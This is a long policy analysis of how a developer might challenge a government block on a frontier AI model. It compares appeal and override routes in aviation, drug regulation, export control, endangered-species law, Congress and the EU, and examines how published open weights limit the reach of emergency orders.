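The FAA can ground aircraft it has already certified by issuing an emergency order. It has done this to whole airliner types only a handful of times since 1979. It grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and lifted the order 20 months later. Before flying the planes again, airlines had to install new flight-control software and retrain their pilots. The FAA also sought public comment on the proposed repairs. The grounding order let companies fly empty aircraft to storage or repair sites,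 but the June order against Anthropic made no similar allowance for repairs.

The aviation system also provides for independent review. If the FAA suspends a pilot's or company's certificate on emergency grounds, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board has five days to answer. If it finds no emergency, it puts the order on hold for the rest of the appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same two time limits but sends the petition to the secretary who issued the order. The bill's sponsors could fix this fairly easily by having someone else review the petition.

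### Export licences

A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to decide an export licence application or refer it to the president. If the reviewing departments disagree, the dispute moves up through a series of committees. If Commerce refuses a licence, the company has 45 days to appeal to the undersecretary who runs the export bureau. The appeal rules set no specific test for reversing a decision and require an answer only within "a reasonable time". The original decision stays in force unless the undersecretary suspends it. There seems to be no regular public count of these appeals.

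It is unclear whether this procedure covers a letter signed by the commerce secretary. If it did, Anthropic would have had to ask Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary, to overrule the secretary.

Licence exceptions work much better because they involve hardly any discretion. They are published rules that let a company export without a licence if the product, destination and customer meet set criteria. In the 1990s, companies needed individual licences to export strong encryption. Now they can export many encryption products on their own assessment, and others 30 days after sending the bureau the technical details. A standing exception for allied governments' cybersecurity agencies would have let those agencies keep using Anthropic's Mythos in June without negotiating.

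Nvidia's case shows how badly individual bargaining can go. In April 2025 Commerce told the company it needed a licence to sell its H20 AI chip to China. In August, after Nvidia's chief executive met Trump, the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales, and Commerce began issuing licences. The payment did nothing to reduce any danger the chips posed in Chinese hands, and if they posed none, it is hard to see why Nvidia should have needed a licence.

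### Endangered species

The Endangered Species Act requires US agencies to make sure that projects they run, fund or permit are unlikely to threaten a listed species' survival. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", can exempt a project from this duty. Its members are:

- the secretaries of agriculture, the army and the interior
- the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration
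- the chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers
- a representative of each affected state, appointed by the president

An exemption needs at least five votes from members present in person. The committee must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of other options, and that it matters regionally or nationally. The statute allows about 190 days from application to vote.

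This exemption was very hard to get for almost fifty years. In its first decisions, in 1979, the committee exempted a dam in Wyoming but refused one in Tennessee, which Congress then exempted by statute. In 1992 it exempted 13 timber sales in Oregon. Environmental groups alleged that the White House had privately pressed members for their votes. A federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that the president and his staff may not lobby the committee in private on a pending case.

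The committee's third exemption was easier to obtain, because the Act requires the committee to grant any exemption that the defence secretary finds necessary for national security. Pete Hegseth made that finding for oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico, and the committee unanimously approved the exemption on 31 March 2026 (TIME, 2026). It voted only 15 days after the Interior Department announced the plan, going by the dates in Harvard EELP's *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026). *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026) called the Gulf exemption the broadest in the law's history.

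The Act wasn't holding up any drilling, although Hegseth argued that environmental lawsuits threatened to halt production and so disrupt military operations. The campaign group Earthjustice objected in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that officials had not denied a single permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) supports this. When a court struck down an earlier set of protections, officials replaced them in time to avoid any gap. Companies had been following the new protections, which were meant partly to stop ships from hitting Rice's whales, of which about 51 remain. Several groups have sued, and one unsettled question is whether the committee should have gone through the full procedure first.

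A clause like this one would be risky in an AI law. Nearly every argument about blocking or releasing a frontier model concerns national security, so the clause could easily replace the ordinary test. It would also give a single official great power over developers, in this case the one who had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk a month before.

### What would carry over to AI

| Route | Who decides | Test | Time allowed | Use |
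| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA appeal | Next manager up | Whether the refusal was right | 30 days for a response | 23 of 140 granted, 2003–14 |
| Expanded access | FDA, if the manufacturer agrees | Serious illness; no comparable treatment; benefit justifies risk | 30 days; emergencies by telephone | 2,261 of 2,288 single-patient applications allowed, fiscal 2023 |
| Emergency use authorization | FDA, after the health secretary declares an emergency | "May be effective"; benefits outweigh risks; no adequate alternative | No limit | More than 400 in 13 months |
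| Right to Try | Patient, doctor and manufacturer | Life-threatening illness; other options exhausted | No limit | 21 drugs, 2018–24 |
| Aviation exemption | FAA | Public interest; no harm to safety, or equal safety | File 120 days ahead | More than 5,000 for drones alone |
| Lifting a grounding | FAA | Repair of the danger | No limit | A handful of airliner types since 1979 |
| Export appeal | Undersecretary | None specified | "A reasonable time" | No regular count |
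| Export licence exception | The exporter, under a published rule | Product, destination and customer fit | None, or 30 days for some encryption | Routine |
| Endangered species, ordinary route | Committee, by five votes | No reasonable alternative; benefits clearly outweigh | About 190 days | Two exemptions, 1979 and 1992 |
| Endangered species, security route | Defence secretary, whose finding binds the committee | Necessary for national security | No limit | One exemption, 2026 |

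**Weights can be copied.** Most of these exemptions are safe to grant because officials can limit and withdraw them. A patient uses up a dose, and an airline's exemption doesn't let other airlines fly. An exemption for hosted access to an AI model is similar, though people may share accounts or pass on what they learn. But if an agency let 20 hospitals keep copies of Wren's weights, one dishonest employee could publish them, and withdrawing the exemption wouldn't undo the leak.

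Exempting a release of weights is more like exempting a project that could wipe out a species, because no later decision can undo the harm. The Endangered Species Committee's ordinary test, which requires a search for alternatives and five votes, would suit it well. Hosted access for a few named defenders could have a much looser test, perhaps modelled on emergency use authorization. Hospitals under attack would have to show that no available model could do the job, and their access would end with the emergency.

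**Officials can't measure capability reliably in advance.** Outlook's appeal succeeded because a second official could read the same trial results and apply the same legal standard as the first. Boeing's engineers knew which software had pushed the MAX's nose down, and pilots could test the fix in flight. An official hearing an appeal about Wren would have weaker evidence, because tests can miss a dangerous ability. The appeal would often only replace one official's guess with another's, though it could still correct plain errors, such as a finding based on the wrong version of the model.

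Temporary and conditional exemptions are therefore more useful for AI than final rulings, but they need short review periods. Replimune has until 2030 to confirm that its drug works, and any AI model released today will be long out of date by then.

**Few companies would apply.** The FDA handles thousands of expanded-access requests a year, so a doctor whose request is refused can find similar cases and ask why officials treated them differently. But perhaps half a dozen American companies build models that a government might want to block. If officials exempted one and refused another, nobody could tell from two decisions whether the officials were being unfair. The exempted company might win over its rival's customers within weeks.

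Even the FDA has had trouble with special treatment. In 2025 Makary began giving vouchers for very fast reviews to companies whose drugs he judged to serve national priorities. Some went to companies that had just agreed to lower their prices in deals with the White House. By November 2026 the agency appeared to have paused the programme (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Lower prices benefit the public, but a president could just as easily reward an AI company for its political support, or delay its release because its chief executive had criticised him.

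If officials published exemptions, journalists and rivals could examine each one closely, because there are so few applicants. Officials should also publish the criteria, which were missing from the June exemption for trusted partners. An AI law could require petitions to be published, as the FAA does, and ban private lobbying, as the 1993 ruling did. Standing exceptions, like those for encryption, would reduce favouritism even more, because a company that met the published conditions would not need to ask for permission. Officials would sometimes have to keep technical details secret, but they would rarely need to withhold the company's name or the length of its exemption.

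### Exemptions for the government itself

Governments often exempt their own activities from the rules they set for companies. The US armed forces certify their own aircraft, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The FRONTIER Act takes a less obvious approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Suppose an intelligence agency used Wren to attack a foreign network, and there was a foreseeable risk that the attack would spread and shut down American hospitals. However many people might die, the commerce secretary could not issue an emergency order on that ground. The exclusion also affects other parts of the bill that use the same definition. Ashgrove's auditor would not have to weigh the danger, and if the hospitals did shut down, the harm would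 not count as the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, one of the incidents that developers must report. (A loss of control over Wren would still count.)

The exclusion covers the federal activity, not the model used in it. If criminals could do the same damage with the public version of Wren, the secretary could act on that risk. An order that made no exception for government users would then cut off the intelligence agency too. The definition leaves some uncertainty about whether a contractor that runs a model for the Pentagon is carrying out an activity of the federal government.

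The word "lawful" is probably a weak safeguard. The definition doesn't name anyone to decide whether an activity is lawful, so the question would fall first to the commerce secretary, who would have to conclude that another department was breaking the law.

The exclusion is reasonable in that military and intelligence work has its own legal limits and a commerce secretary is a poor judge of it. But the secretary works for the president, who could already stop an order that interfered with a military operation. In practice, the exclusion would keep such risks out of audits, incident reports and the notices Congress receives about orders. A classified report to the congressional intelligence committees would protect the same secrets and still inform lawmakers.

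Exempting government agencies from a block also gives officials less reason to end it. When Commerce eased its order on 26 June, some federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again while most of Anthropic's customers still could not. Such an agency has a powerful tool that its adversaries and the public lack, and it may well be in no hurry to see the block lifted. If Congress wants agencies to keep using blocked models, for example to find and repair flaws, it could make their exemption expire after a few weeks unless an official outside those agencies renews it.

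## Whether a legislature can override a block

When officials refuse to end a block, a developer may ask the legislature to end it. A legislature can override an agency by canceling its decision, and it can override a veto by enacting a bill that a president or governor has refused to sign. Congress may have to do both, because it can cancel an agency's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

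### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have let courts block the release of some AI models, and the legislature did not override him. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would not have needed official approval for a release, but the attorney general could have asked a court to forbid one.

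The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This objection is only partly fair, because size and cost determined which models the bill covered, but whether a developer could release a covered model depended on the danger it posed.

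According to NBC Bay Area, overriding a veto in California requires votes from two thirds of all members of each house, not just those present. That means 54 of 80 in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. When SB 1047 passed, it received three more votes than an override requires in the Senate, but six fewer in the Assembly. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) listed an override vote as pending, but the Senate never held it.

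Even with six more votes, the legislature might not have overridden the veto. CalMatters (2024) found that about 90% of the bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed with more than two thirds of the vote, yet legislators let the vetoes stand. A politics professor attributed this to party loyalty and self-protection. The legislature last overrode the veto of a bill in 1979 (Micheli, 2024, *Data on California Veto Overrides*).

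The bill's author, Scott Wiener, later introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety reports but omits the first bill's ban on dangerous releases.

### Why one house of Congress cannot cancel an order

For about fifty years, Congress could override agencies much more easily, using the legislative veto. It wrote laws that gave officials a power but let one or both houses cancel particular uses of it without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ended the practice in a case about a student who had overstayed his visa.

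Jagdish Rai Chadha was born in Kenya and held a British passport. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because being deported would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either house of Congress reverse such a decision, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five others. It passed the resolution four days after a member introduced it, without debate or a recorded vote, and before members had a printed text.

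In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not use its own vote to override the attorney general's decision not to deport Chadha. Without the statutory clause that allowed such a vote, Congress could have forced the deportation only by passing a law. The vote was therefore a kind of lawmaking, and under the Constitution a bill must pass both houses and go to the president, who can veto it.

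The same reasoning applies to AI. If Congress gave the commerce secretary power to halt models but let the House cancel an order on its own, the House's vote would have no legal effect. A vote by both houses would also have no effect if they did not send the measure to the president.

The Court struck out only the veto clause and left the attorney general's power in place. Members of Congress might agree to a broad emergency power in an AI law because they could cancel its misuse, and a court might then remove that check but keep the power. In his dissent, Justice Byron White similarly argued that Congress would have to choose between writing every detail into law itself and handing over power without control. Powell (1983), in *INS v. Chadha*, agreed with the result but was uneasy about a ruling that affected "literally hundreds" of statutes. He would have decided the case on the narrower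 ground that the House had judged an individual without any of a court's safeguards.

### The votes needed after a veto

Suppose the commerce secretary blocks Wren, a model from the invented company Ashgrove, and the block lasts all summer. Congress considers a joint resolution to cancel it. A joint resolution works like a bill, so the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The House passes the resolution by 220 votes to 215 and the Senate by 52 to 48. The president, whose secretary issued the order, vetoes the resolution.

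Each house must now pass the resolution again with two thirds of those voting. With full attendance, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Ashgrove's supporters need 70 more representatives and 15 more senators. The president can keep Wren offline with the support of 34 senators, even if every member of the House votes to override.

Even a large majority in Congress would struggle to override a block. After winning the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats will hold 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. If all of them voted to override a veto by President Trump, they would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An ordinary resolution might not even reach the president, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes.

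Congress sometimes reverses a single decision when the president is willing to sign the bill. In January 1979, a committee refused to exempt a Tennessee dam from the Endangered Species Act. The dam's supporters then put an exemption into a spending bill, which President Carter reluctantly signed that September. A must-pass spending bill is probably a blocked developer's best chance too, because a president who vetoes it puts other programmes at risk.

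A spending bill can also stop officials from enforcing a rule without repealing it. Since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the ban could halt prosecutions of people who had followed state law, but it warned that the government could prosecute them later if Congress restored the money. A company would be wary of relaunching a blocked model under a similar ban, because it could be penalized for disobeying the order if the next budget restored money for enforcement.

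### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to cancel agency rules. An agency must send each new rule to Congress, which then generally has 60 days to act on a joint resolution of disapproval. *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the Act's Senate procedure. If a committee has not dealt with the resolution after 20 days, 30 senators can bring it to the floor. Debate is limited to ten hours, so opponents can't filibuster the resolution, and it needs only a simple majority to pass.

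The president can still veto the resolution. If it becomes law, the rule is void and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form", as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

The Act would almost certainly not have covered the June letter to Anthropic, because it excludes both orders and "rules of particular applicability". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress on these questions, explains both exclusions in *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). An order settles a particular case, and the definition expressly includes licensing. A rule of particular applicability is addressed to an identified entity and concerns what that entity may do, given its circumstances. In the letter, Howard Lutnick named one company and two models and told the company what it could not export without a licence. The Act therefore excludes the letter whether it counts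 as an order or a rule. The letter's effect on hundreds of millions of users doesn't change this, because GAO's test depends on whom the agency addressed.

General export controls are different. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether that announcement was itself a rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that it was, because it applied to every exporter. (GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, since Commerce has never finished rescinding it.)

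Six days later Warren had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Commerce had not sent the announcement to Congress. When an agency fails to submit a rule, Congress treats the printing of a GAO opinion as a submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*. The fast procedure then becomes available. But GAO took almost six months to answer Warren, much longer than the 18 days the June block lasted.

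If Commerce had published a temporary control on all models with certain hacking abilities, as the law firm Mayer Brown suggested, Congress could have used the fast procedure against it. By writing privately to one company instead, the department avoided both that procedure and public comment.

Congress has used the Act before to cancel decisions that GAO said were not rules. Federal law lets California set stricter limits on vehicle pollution if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. GAO decided in 2023 that these waivers are orders, but in February 2025 the EPA sent three of them to Congress as rules. Congress voted to cancel all three, against the advice of GAO and the Senate parliamentarian, and President Trump signed the resolutions. Legal Planet (2025), an environmental law blog, had warned that if Congress ignored GAO, it could apply the Act to any licence or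 order.

Courts might not stop it, because the Act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. California and other states are challenging the 2025 repeals. At a February hearing, the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*).

California did better when it sued before Congress had voted. The EPA sent four more waivers to Congress in June 2026, and in September Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to withdraw its reclassification of them as rules. She reasoned that if an agency could escape review by changing a label, it could do so with any decision. Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke Six of California’s Waivers* predicts an appeal and notes that a judge may be much more reluctant to undo something Congress has already done.

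This precedent would rarely help a blocked developer. The EPA wanted Congress to cancel the waivers, but a commerce secretary who has just blocked a model has no reason to ask Congress to cancel the order. A later administration could ask, but it could also withdraw the order itself. Its only reason to involve Congress would be to stop its successors from issuing a similar one.

Even where the Act clearly applies, a resolution can fail for lack of votes. The minority party can force the Senate to vote, but it often loses. Resolutions against two of the Trump administration's immigration rules failed at the first step in 2026, by 47 votes to 50 in April and by 46 to 48 in June.

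### Arms sales and national emergencies

Congress has found majorities against the president under two older laws. Both originally let Congress act without the president's signature, but Congress had to rewrite them after *Chadha*.

The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress before a major arms sale and wait, usually 30 days, or 15 for close allies. Congress can use that time to pass a joint resolution against the sale. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the wait for 22 sales, worth about $8 billion, to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions of disapproval, and Trump vetoed all three. The Senate tried to override the vetoes on 29 July:

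| Senate vote | In favour | Against | Votes needed for two thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First resolution | 45 | 40 | 57 |
| Second resolution | 45 | 39 | 56 |
| Third resolution | 46 | 41 | 58 |

The resolutions had started in the Senate, so the House never voted on the vetoes. Congress appears never to have stopped an arms sale by joint resolution, though members have sometimes won changes by objecting before the formal notice. In these votes, Congress was trying to block sales the executive had allowed. Ashgrove would want Congress to allow a release the executive had blocked, but overriding a veto would still take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

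The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets Congress end an emergency the president has declared, and sets short deadlines for committees and floor votes. In early 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of overriding him, with 248 of the 286 votes it needed. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had planned to end the emergency himself a month later.

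Ending an emergency would also be a poor way to lift a block on an AI model. It would work only if the order rested on emergency powers, as most US sanctions do, and the June order did not. It would also remove the basis for any other measures that depended on the same emergency, so a senator who wanted Wren back online might have to vote to end sanctions on a foreign government's hackers.

### Making the executive win the vote

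A law can make a block expire unless Congress votes to extend it. This is compatible with *Chadha* because the block expires under its original terms, without a vote, and Congress extends it by passing a law. Similarly, the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose certain tariffs for 150 days, and only Congress can extend them.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary renew a 90-day order any number of times. If renewal required an act of Congress instead, the secretary would have to win a majority in both houses before the order against Wren expired on 24 July, and either house could end the block by doing nothing. Ashgrove would then need 218 representatives or 51 senators to vote against renewal, instead of needing the support of 290 representatives and 67 senators.

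Presidents have sometimes evaded such deadlines. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that its limited role did not amount to "hostilities". An expiry date should work better for AI because the company can act on its own. Once the order lapsed, Ashgrove could turn Wren back on, and the government would need another legal basis to stop it.

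If a block lapses unless Congress acts, a dangerous model could become available because of a budget fight or the August recess, since Congress often fails to act for unrelated reasons. The law would need to guarantee a vote in both houses by a fixed date, with no filibuster, and perhaps allow one short extension if Congress was away. An accidental lapse is riskier for unpublished weights than for hosted access, because Congress could not reverse the publication of weights.

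A waiting period puts less pressure on officials, because Congress still has to pass a law to stop them. A 2017 law requires the president to notify Congress before easing certain sanctions on Russia, and then wait at least 30 days. When the Treasury proposed to lift sanctions on the aluminium company Rusal, the House voted 362–53 in January 2019 for a resolution to stop it. In the Senate, 57 members voted to take up the same resolution, but 60 were needed, so the sanctions ended without the president having to use his veto.

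A waiting period would suit a permanent rule on frontier models, but not an emergency. If Commerce announced that it would shut Wren down in 30 days because the model had found flaws in hospital software, attackers would have 30 days to use the model.

Mandatory reports, like the notices to committees in the FRONTIER Act, do not end a block, but they give legislators a chance to object to secret orders they might otherwise not know about.

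| Design | What must happen to end a block | If Congress does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legislative veto | A vote by one or both houses; unconstitutional since 1983 | The block continues |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Majorities in both houses, and the president's signature or two thirds of each house | The block continues |
| Expiry unless approved | Nothing | The block ends |
| Waiting period | A law passed before the block starts | The block starts |
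| Mandatory report | A separate law | The block continues |

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, with disclosure, court review and "even potential congressional override regardless of the authority used". The best part of the proposal is that the override would apply whatever authority officials used. It would cover an export-control letter as well as an order under a new AI law, so officials could not avoid it by choosing a different statute.

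But the think tank does not say how the override would work. Its main worry is that a president might punish some companies and favour others. An ordinary override by joint resolution would be weakest in that case, because the president who abused the power could veto it. It would mostly help with orders the president no longer cared about. Making orders expire unless Congress approves them would serve the think tank's purpose much better, particularly if the rule applied to any federal action that took a named model offline.

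### The European Parliament and Council

The European Union allows the kind of veto that *Chadha* forbids. The AI Act lets the European Commission change some of its details, such as the computing threshold for systemic risk, through "delegated acts". The Commission must notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can stop the act by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by another three. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority, a threshold based on the number of states and their populations. No president can veto the objection, and either body can also revoke the Commission's delegated power.

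European legislators can therefore stop a general rule much more easily than Congress can. But they cannot stop an order to withdraw a single model, which the developer has to challenge in court. Much like the Congressional Review Act, the EU's objection procedure lets legislators check general rules but leaves individual cases to officials and judges.

### Congress compared with an administrative appeal

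One good reason for that division is speed. Drug companies usually get an answer to an appeal within 30 days. Under the Congressional Review Act, a hostile Senate committee can hold a resolution for 20 days, which is longer than the June block on Anthropic's models lasted. The House has no equivalent fast procedure, and if a resolution passes both chambers, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Officials may well lift a block sooner if Congress threatens to act, but Congress can also put pressure on them through an angry hearing, which requires no formal power to override.

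Secret evidence is a problem for both appeals and congressional overrides. An appeal officer with a security clearance can read the whole file and question the people who tested the model. Congress can show classified evidence to its members, but most of the 535 would probably vote on a summary from their party's leaders. Chadha's case shows the risk of relying on a summary. The House took away his right to stay in the country after a committee member said that he and five others, out of 340 people, had not met the hardship test, and he had no chance to answer.

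Few members of Congress could judge whether a new filter makes Wren safe, and those who wanted technical help would probably turn to CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order. But once testers have established that Wren can find flaws in hospital software, whether the benefit to defenders justifies the risk to patients is not a technical question. An elected legislature has a better claim to decide it than an appeal officer does.

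The Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site shows how a legislature can override a political objection and still leave a safety review in place. Federal law let Nevada block the site, and let Congress override the state by joint resolution. Nevada's governor objected in April 2002, both houses voted to override him, and President Bush signed the resolution 106 days after the objection. The site still needed a licence from the nuclear regulator, which would review its safety. It never received one, and no waste has been stored there. If Congress overrode an order against Wren in the same way, it could set aside the secretary's policy objection and still leave the repair to be tested.

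Accountability is the strongest argument for involving Congress. Members cast recorded votes and face elections, while an appeal officer usually works for the administration that imposed the block. But voters will rarely choose a senator because of one AI model, while the affected companies will care a great deal about the vote. A federal court could forbid the White House to lobby the endangered species committee in private because the committee was deciding a case under set rules, but nobody could impose a similar ban on lobbying Congress. A large developer with offices in many states would have a much better chance of winning a special law than a small laboratory with the same evidence.

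Congress is therefore better suited to deciding whether to continue a general control or a block that has lasted for months. A developer that wants a block lifted within a week needs to appeal to someone who can understand the test results and did not sign the order.

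## Open-weight release and foreign models

Appeals, lawsuits and acts of Congress end a block by changing a legal decision. A block can also lose its effect while the decision stands, if the developer has already published the model's weights or a foreign laboratory publishes the weights of a similar model.

### What publication makes permanent

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that when a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up its power to monitor users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Copies can then run on private machines that nobody monitors.

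People who have a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and some open models hardly refuse in the first place. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

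The June dispute over Fable 5 ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, the classifier would have applied only to people who kept using Anthropic's own service.

The size of the best open models gives governments some leverage. Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published its model Kimi K3 in July as a 1.56-terabyte download. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, needs about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed, which rules out almost any home computer, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Most people who want to use such a model will rent access from a hosting company, and a government can send that company an order. But a well-funded criminal group could rent or buy the machines, and a state certainly could. The leverage also fades over time. Models small enough for a consumer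 graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding listed in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

### Export law and published weights

The export law that Commerce used in June does little against a published model. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover unclassified technology and software that someone has made public without restricting further distribution. Posting a file on a website that anyone can visit is enough. If Ashgrove, the invented company, had published the weights of its model Wren on 1 March, an export-control letter on 12 March would not have applied to them.

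A letter that arrived before publication would raise a harder question, because the rules would still cover the weights. Ashgrove could argue that it may publish anyway, because publishing takes the weights outside the rules. Commerce could reply that uploading a file to a site foreigners can read is itself an export, and that it happens before the file counts as published. This reply seems weak, because the exclusion would then have almost no effect on anything first published online. But Ashgrove would risk criminal penalties if it published and a court sided with Commerce.

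A model's licence terms could also matter. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model but requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If an American developer used the same terms, Commerce might argue that the developer had restricted further distribution and so had never published the model. The developer would have the better argument, because a limit on selling a hosted service doesn't stop anyone from passing on the file.

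Commerce could narrow the exclusion by changing its regulations. The exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files used to make guns, so Commerce could add one for the weights of models with certain hacking abilities. It has not done so, and even the AI Diffusion Rule covered only unpublished weights. Such a change would apply to every developer, so Congress could use the fast procedure in the Congressional Review Act to overturn it.

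Even then, Commerce would have trouble reaching a Chinese laboratory that trains a model in China and posts it from there. US export rules generally apply to foreign-made technology only if it contains, or derives from, enough controlled American technology. An American who downloads the model is importing it, and export law does not regulate imports.

### Whom a FRONTIER Act order would bind

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would create emergency orders, covers the publication of weights because it defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could therefore forbid Ashgrove from publishing Wren's weights while still allowing hosted access.

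An order issued after publication would bind only Ashgrove, its affiliates, their successors, and people who know of the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. US courts use nearly the same words for injunctions and read them narrowly. In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), Judge Learned Hand held that an injunction binds people who knowingly help the defendant break it, but not someone who acts independently. A hospital that downloaded Wren in March and runs it on its own machines needs nothing further from Ashgrove, so it would probably be free to continue even if it knew of the order.

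A separate rule extends the order to modified versions of the named model, including versions merged with another model or quantized (stored less precisely to save space). The order covers derived models, which learn largely from the named model, only if they are developed after the named model's developer has received the order. It would therefore cover a modified copy of Wren made in February, but not a model that a rival trained on Wren's answers that month.

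Using a model breaches the order only if the order covers both the model and the person using it.

| Who has the model | Does the order cover the model? | Does the order bind the person? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ashgrove, on its own download page | Yes | Yes |
| A cloud company running Wren under a contract with Ashgrove | Yes | Probably, once it knows of the order |
| A hosting site where Ashgrove itself posted the files | Yes | Arguably, once it knows of the order |
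| A hospital with its own copy | Yes | Probably not |
| A start-up selling a modified Wren | Yes | Probably not |
| A foreign laboratory that later trains a new model on Wren's answers | Yes | Probably not, and enforcement abroad would be difficult |

The rule on modified models therefore does little to stop anyone who is independent of Ashgrove.

The secretary might be able to issue a new order against the start-up by name. The bill allows orders against a "frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model, and it counts the computing power used in the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning Wren could then count as a frontier developer, because the computing power Ashgrove used to train Wren would count toward the start-up's total. That reading fits the text fairly well. An order of this kind would not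 work against the hospital, which has not trained a model. The secretary would also have to find each start-up and make a separate determination about what it was doing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act's definition

A developer that only publishes weights could fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill also in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill applies only to a company that operates an AI system whose development cost meets a set threshold, makes that system available through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

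If Ashgrove posts Wren's weights and offers no hosted version, it may still operate Wren in its own offices, which would satisfy the first part. A download page is not an interface to a running model, though the government could call it a "similar mechanism". The revenue test is harder to meet, because a company that gives a model away may earn very little from it, so Ashgrove could fail to qualify even if it were worth billions.

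Moonshot publishes its models and also sells hosted access to them, so the definition would cover it if the revenue were high enough. An order could then block American users from Moonshot's own service, but people could still run the published copies. A large American cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting Kimi would also be a covered entity, and an order would be much easier to enforce against it than against Moonshot.

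The bill requires the homeland security secretary to update the definition every year and to consider how developers make weights available. The secretary might then include companies that only publish weights. But nobody could meet the bill's shutdown requirement for copies on other people's machines. Unless the secretary wrote a different duty for such companies, including them would effectively ban them from publishing weights, and Congress ought to make that choice openly.

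### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Kimi K3 was nevertheless the largest open model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

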